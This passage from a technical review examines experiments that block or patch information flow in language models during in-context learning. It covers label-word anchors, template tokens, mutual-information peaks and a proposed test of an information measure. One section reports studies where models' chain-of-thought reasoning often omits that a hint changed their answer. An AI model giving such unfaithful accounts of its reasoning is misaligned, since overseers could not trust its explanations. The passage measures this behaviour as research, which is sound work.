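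Conklin and colleagues also measured separately how much information comes from the current token and how much the preceding tokens add. In better models, a smaller share came from the token itself and a larger share from the one to three tokens before it. Model size might explain some of this difference, since larger models usually score higher on benchmarks. In the OLMo2 family, the version with 1 billion weights had more information from the current token and less from its context than the larger versions did.

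Context information in this sense is close to what IE is meant to capture, and the exact values of the two are equal for the second country in a list. But Chen and colleagues mostly varied the texts, whereas Conklin and colleagues kept the texts the same and varied the model, so the variety of the texts can't explain the correlations Conklin and colleagues found.

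## Experiments that block or alter the flow between tokens

Most of the measurements so far relate the information in hidden states to accuracy. But a hidden state can carry information that the model never uses, so researchers also cut or alter the connections between tokens and check whether the answer changes. Researchers have traced much of the route from demonstrations to answers this way, without using mutual information. Chen and colleagues report no such experiment for IE.

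### Removing a path and keeping only a path

Suppose a researcher suspects that in the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the final colon gets information about the task from "cold" and "short". A necessity test blocks the colon's attention to those two words. If the model no longer answers "late", that path was necessary. A sufficiency test instead blocks all the other paths, and if the model still answers "late", the path from those two words was enough.

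The two tests can give different results. If two paths both carry the information that the task is opposites to the colon, blocking only one may change nothing, even though either path would be enough to identify the task. If one path carries the task and another carries the word "early", the model needs both, and neither is enough on its own.

Cutting any connection might damage a model, so researchers compare the effect of cutting the suspected path with that of cutting the same number of random connections. This test is lenient because most connections in a prompt matter very little. A stricter test would use random connections that receive as much attention as those in the suspected path.

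The method of removal also affects the result. Setting attention weights to zero deletes everything the connection carries, including signs that the prompt contains demonstrations, and can produce hidden states unlike any the model had in training. Patching is more selective because it replaces the connection's values with those from a run on a second prompt. If the second prompt has the same punctuation but different words, the model loses only the information about the words.

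A correlation with accuracy is weaker evidence than an intervention, because anything that grows with prompt length will correlate with accuracy as long as accuracy also improves with length. An intervention keeps the prompt the same and changes one part of the computation, so prompt length can't explain the result.

### Label words as anchors

Wang and colleagues ran an early set of these experiments on GPT2-XL and GPT-J (6 billion weights). The prompts came from four classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the type of a question, the topic of a news article and the emotion in a dialogue. Wang and colleagues proposed that label words such as "Positive" gather information from the demonstrations in early layers and pass it to the final position in later layers. They called the label words anchors.

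The idea came from a saliency score for each attention weight:

I_l = | Σ_h A_{h,l} ⊙ ∂L/∂A_{h,l} |

Here A_{h,l} contains the attention weights of head h in layer l, L is the loss on the right label, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The entry in row i and column j scores the flow from word j to word i. With a single head, a weight of 0.3 and a gradient of −2 give a score of 0.6, so setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.6 if the loss changed linearly with the weight. The score is therefore a quick prediction of the result of a blocking experiment. The prediction can fail badly when the model already gives the right answer a probability close to 1. Small changes to the weights then barely affect the loss, so the score is close to zero even for a path whose removal would make the answer wrong.

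Saliency differs from mutual information. A researcher can calculate saliency for a single prompt, where the mutual information between two hidden states is zero. The calculation also uses the right answer, which IE doesn't use. A path can carry many bits about the prompt and still have zero saliency if the answer doesn't depend on those bits.

For each layer, Wang and colleagues averaged the saliency over three groups of word pairs:

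- from the text before a label word to that label word
- from the label words to the final position
- between all other pairs of words

The flow into label words was strong in early layers, and the flow from label words to the final position dominated in later ones. Both usually exceeded the average flow between other pairs of tokens. But these are averages per pair, so the other pairs could together carry more of the flow even if each carries little. In the film-review task, the demonstrations had about 18 tokens and the query 19, which makes about 666 pairs, and only two of them join a label word to the final position.

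To test the early stage, the researchers stopped label words from attending to earlier tokens in either the first five layers or the last five. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the model's five most probable words overlapped with the original five. Blocking the first five layers changed the output considerably. Blocking the last five had little effect, as did isolating random non-label words.

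For one news article, the model's five most probable words normally included "World", "Technology" and "Politics". With the flow blocked in the first five layers, none of the original five remained, and the new ones included a line break, "The" and "Google". "World" was still the most probable of the four labels, so the model could still identify the article's topic but no longer predicted the right kind of word. The block also cut label words off from format words such as "Answer:", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the demonstrations' content from that of their format.

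The evidence for the later stage is mostly correlational. Wang and colleagues used the final position's attention to each label word to predict which label the model would choose. In late layers, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) approached 0.8, so if the model chooses a given label for one prompt but not for another, attention to that label is higher in the first prompt about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Attention to a label might cause the model to choose it, or something else might cause both.

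Multiplying the attention weights on label words by learned factors comes closer to a causal test. This raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, so changing attention to label words can change the answer. However, the factors were trained on labelled examples to give right answers, so the result shows that the path can be useful but doesn't show how much the unmodified model relies on it.

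They also ran something like a sufficiency test, in which they gave the model only the query and the saved hidden states of the demonstrations' label words and format words. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Kept from the demonstrations | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.90 | 56.82 |
| Hidden states of label and format words | 45.04 | 55.59 |
| Label and format words as plain text | 38.77 | 40.83 |
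| Hidden states of format words and random other words | 39.96 | 31.51 |
| The same, for the best of 20 random choices | 41.72 | 52.34 |

The plain words did much worse than their hidden states, so the states must contain something useful from the rest of the demonstrations. In GPT-J, the label words' states were almost enough when combined with those of the format words. With only the label words' states, the model favoured common words such as "the" over any label. The best random choice of words in GPT-J came within about 3 points of the label words, so label words aren't the only place where GPT-J stores what it needs.

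### The colon before the label

Later experiments moved part of the gathering to a different token. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed three steps for classification prompts:

1. The model summarises each text in the hidden state of the token just before the label, typically a colon.
2. Attention copies this summary from the colon to the label word, which then represents both the text and its label.
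3. The final colon finds label words whose texts resemble the query and copies their labels.

To locate the summaries, they compared hidden states with the output of a separate model built to represent whole sentences. For each of 512 texts, they checked how many of its 64 nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Hidden states at the colon matched best. Those at label words matched fairly well even before any layer had run, but only because texts with the same label tend to be similar and a label word such as "positive" starts with the same vector wherever it occurs.

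They then set the attention weights for each step to zero in Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations, the unmodified model averaged 68.55% accuracy over six tasks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after they cut the connections in every layer.

| Connections cut | Change in accuracy | Same number of random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −30.60 | −1.61 |
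| Query text to the final colon | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Colon to label word | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Label words to the final colon | −10.22 | −0.06 |

Blocking any of the steps lowers accuracy more than blocking random connections does, but the sizes of the drops don't fit a single chain that carries all the information. Removing the demonstrations lowers accuracy by 17.90 points. Blocking the connection from the label words to the final colon would lower it by the same amount if all the help from demonstrations passed through that connection. The actual drop is 10.22 points, so about 43% of the benefit must reach the answer another way. Blocking the copy from colon to label word lowers accuracy by only 3.42 points.

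Cho, Kato and colleagues attribute the difference to bypasses. For instance, the model can pass information directly from earlier colons to the final one, because it has already computed a prediction at each earlier colon for that demonstration. Cutting the connections between colons reduced performance by 1.56 points. Several copies of the three steps may also run in parallel, and the model can judge the query partly from what it learned in training. The researchers call the three-step circuit dominant, which is generous because it explains little more than half of the benefit.

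In the first row of the table, cutting the demonstration texts off from their colons leaves an accuracy of about 38%, well below the 51% the model reaches with no demonstrations. Losing the information in the demonstrations can't explain this gap, since a prompt without demonstrations lacks that information too. The damaged hidden states must be disrupting the rest of the model's computation. A large drop after zeroing is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information a path carried.

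### Templates and punctuation

A colon is part of the template, the fixed wording that recurs in each demonstration. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on three types of token: template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:", stopwords (punctuation and common function words) and content words. After the model had read the whole prompt, they masked some of the hidden states from the query but always left the labels visible.

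Llama 2 7B averaged 70.7% accuracy when the query could see everything and 36.0% without demonstrations. Accuracy was 67.3% when the query could see only the template tokens and labels, 59.4% when it could see stopwords instead of template tokens, and 37.9% when it could see content words instead. Seeing the content words directly therefore added almost nothing, although a person would use those words to learn the task.

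The content words did help indirectly. Deleting them from the prompt hurt accuracy much more than hiding them from the query, reducing it from 72.8% to 54.9% in the first Llama 7B model. Evidently, some information from the content words had reached the query through other tokens. This supports the general idea of anchors but expands the list of tokens that can serve as anchors.

The results on which tokens are necessary are harder to trust. Hiding template tokens from the query in Llama 2 7B reportedly lowered accuracy by 32.8 points, compared with 3.8 for content words and 2.5 for stopwords. But the published values for hiding template tokens are identical to those for showing only content words, both on average and in all four tasks listed separately. Stopwords should have remained visible when template tokens were hidden, and showing only stopwords gave 59.4% accuracy. The 32.8-point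 drop probably comes from hiding both template tokens and stopwords.

In Gemma 3 4B, hiding the template tokens left an average accuracy of 81.4% on three tasks, and stopwords alone gave 80.4%. If these values are right, the model stores the same useful information in both places and does not need both. Testing whether one type of token is necessary would then miss that type's contribution.

### Demonstrations that read earlier demonstrations

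Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, point out that zeroing a path can show that it is important but not that it is sufficient. To test sufficiency in Gemma-2 2B, they patched everything outside a chosen set of paths with values from prompts that had random words but the same separators, so the model could still recognise the layout.

The simplest set of paths follows the earlier proposals. Information flows from each demonstration's input to its own output word, and from those output words and the query to the final separator, but not between demonstrations. For the prompt about opposites, "cold" would draw on "hot", "short" would draw on "tall", and the final colon would draw on "cold", "short" and "early".

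The table gives accuracy in percent with ten demonstrations. In the last column, the researchers added the extra paths they judged necessary for each task.

| Task | Full model | Separate demonstrations | With chosen extra paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 100 | 96 | 96 (none added) |
| Present to past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Person to sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 | 80 |
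| Capitalise a word | 99 | 55 | 97 |

The simple set is nearly enough for three tasks but fails on the capitals and capitalisation tasks. Most of the missing accuracy returns when information can also flow from earlier demonstrations to later ones, through connections from input to input or from output to output, which the researchers call contextualisation. Each test used only 100 queries, so differences of a few points mean little, but the two failures are far too large to be due to chance. The same paths recovered at least 90% of the full accuracy in Gemma-2 models with 9 and 27 billion weights, although the researchers had chosen them using the smaller model.

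They also used patching to test what each path carries. When they replaced the output words' contribution to the final separator with values from other prompts for the same task, the model remained accurate, so the path must carry information about the task rather than the particular words. When they used mismatched pairs such as "France" with "London", the model failed on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, matching people with sports, it retained over 90% of its accuracy, probably because a person followed by a sport is enough to suggest the task. This may explain why wrong labels do little harm in some experiments and a lot in others.

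Bakalova and colleagues report a result that conflicts with the third step proposed by Cho, Kato and colleagues, in which the query retrieves similar demonstrations. When they used values from other prompts for the same task to determine how much attention each demonstration receives, accuracy barely changed, so the model wasn't relying on demonstrations that resembled the query.

The disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. A sentiment prompt usually contains the right label already, so copying it from a similar review is a good strategy. A prompt about capitals doesn't contain the new capital, so the model has to learn the relation and apply it. The same is true of the prompt about opposites, which doesn't contain "late".

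Demonstrations influence each other even more when some are ambiguous. The verb "put" is the same in the present and past tense, so a demonstration using it fits both the tense task and copying the word. When seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous, the full model answered 95% of queries correctly, but accuracy fell to 56% with only the simple set of paths. Restoring a larger set of paths, including some through separators, raised accuracy to about 90%.

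The researchers then looked for the demonstrations that settle the ambiguity. They replaced what the final separator reads from the three clear demonstrations with values from prompts in which every demonstration was clear. If the model represented a clear demonstration the same way in every prompt, this should not have lowered accuracy, but accuracy fell from 90% to 46%. Making the same replacement for the seven ambiguous demonstrations did not lower accuracy. The model apparently strengthens or changes its representation of a clear demonstration when there are ambiguous ones around it.

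Counting the bits of information about the prompt wouldn't show which demonstrations distinguish the two tasks, because ten different verbs are equally varied whether or not their past and present tenses look the same.

### Testing peaks of mutual information

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an information measure to choose what to cut, which none of the experiments above did. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. At each generated token, they measured the dependence between the model's hidden state and the hidden state it produces when it reads the correct answer.

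They used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which compares similarities within one set of vectors with similarities within another. HSIC can detect many kinds of dependence, but it doesn't give a value in bits, and their curves describe individual problems instead of a population. It is therefore safer to treat the values as scores of dependence.

The curves peaked suddenly at 0.5% to 5% of the steps, depending on the model. Decoding the hidden states at these peaks often gave words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Preventing the models from writing such words considerably reduced their performance on mathematics problems, whereas banning the same number of other words had little effect.

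The experiment shows that the words matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the peaks. The ban applied wherever a model would have written "Wait", whether or not the score was high there. A random word from the vocabulary may also rarely come up, so banning it would change little text. A better comparison would ban equally common words, or block "Wait" only at peaks in one condition and only away from peaks in the other.

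Qian and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect high mutual information to improve answers. They state that a model's probability of error is at most

½ [H(y) − I(y; h₁, …, h_T)]

where y is the correct answer and h₁ to h_T are the hidden states, with entropies in bits. If the states leave 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the answer, the error should be at most 20%. This is true of the best possible guess from the hidden states, but a model needn't make that guess. Its states could identify the answer perfectly while its output was always wrong, in which case the formula would give 0 and the actual error would be 100%. The formula also counts shared information only once, so ten peaks that reveal the same fact about the answer are worth no more than one.

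### A measure that ranked models the wrong way round

An intervention can also produce a misleading number. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, studied whether a model's written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, reflects how it reached its answer. They set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
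- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Sufficiency here concerns what an outside reader could infer from the text, so it is weaker than the keep-only test on a model's internal paths. A chain of thought could be sufficient even if the model had chosen the answer in advance. Unlike necessity, sufficiency can be tested without an intervention.

One necessity measure hides the reasoning from the answer and calculates how much the model's probabilities change, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities). Another uses gradients, much as saliency does, to find what share of the answer's sensitivity comes from the reasoning rather than the prompt.

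To check the measures, they gave two models difficult science questions with a hint and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged that the reasoning admitted the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. On the divergence-based measure of necessity, the difference between the models was statistically significant but in the wrong direction, with a lower score for Qwen3-8B. The gradient-based measures ranked the models as expected.

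The hint itself may be responsible, because it stays in the prompt when the reasoning is hidden. A model that openly used the hint in its reasoning could use it again and give the same answer. The divergence also depends on the probabilities a model gives each answer without its reasoning. Suppose two models both give answer B a probability of 0.99 after reasoning. Without the reasoning, one gives A and B 0.5 each, and the other gives A 0.99. The divergences are about 0.9 and 6.5 bits, although both models are confident in B only with the reasoning.

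The success of the gradient measures is also limited evidence. With only two models to rank, a measure that ordered them at random would be right half the time. The judges also assessed only whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, not whether the model used the reasoning to produce its answer. Jia and colleagues do at least compare their measures with something external, and that comparison showed that one score had a statistically clear difference between the models in the wrong direction. A difference in IE between two models could also be statistically clear but misleading.

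### An intervention that would test information emergence

A good first experiment would leave the model unchanged. It would use 16 words with opposites as queries and put the same two demonstrations, made from other words, before every query. Accuracy should be much higher than without demonstrations. But the final colon's hidden state can vary only with the query word, so its exact macro mutual information in later layers is 4 bits with or without the demonstrations. The 4-bit figure follows from the definition of IE and isn't a published result.

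Exact IE would still rise from 2 bits to 3.6, for a reason unrelated to learning. Without demonstrations, the micro terms are 4 bits for the query word and 0 for the colon, which average 2. With demonstrations, the prompt has ten tokens and only one varies, so the average falls to 0.4. Two demonstrations with the wrong opposites, such as "hot: short, tall: cold", would raise IE by the same amount.

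Comparing correct with incorrect demonstrations is therefore a fair test, because the number of possible prompts, the length and the tokens stay the same and only the usefulness of the demonstrations changes. If the estimated IE is no higher for correct demonstrations, it doesn't reflect what the model has learned from them. If it is higher, the estimate may reflect how the model arranges its hidden states, and the difference would be worth locating inside the model.

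For that, a researcher could adapt the patching method of Bakalova and colleagues to prompts with varied demonstrations:

1. Divide the connections into groups, such as those from demonstration outputs to the final colon and those between demonstrations.
2. Patch one group at a time with values from a single prompt of random words, and estimate how far IE falls at the final colon. Using one fixed prompt prevents the replacement from adding variety of its own.
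3. Rank the groups by this fall before looking at any answers.
4. Apply the same patches and measure accuracy, then repeat with random connections that receive similar amounts of attention.
5. Keep only the highest-ranked groups, patch everything else and measure accuracy again.

If IE identifies what the model uses, patching the highest-ranked groups should reduce accuracy more than patching the random connections, and keeping the highest-ranked groups should preserve most of the accuracy. The estimates would have to come from held-out prompts and be corrected for missing matches. Otherwise, the ranking might reflect errors in the critic.

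An especially informative patch would replace the demonstrations' contribution with values from one other valid prompt for the same task. In Gemma-2 2B, answers stayed correct after a similar replacement. If IE fell sharply while the answers stayed correct, most of what IE measured would be information about particular words that the model doesn't need for the task.
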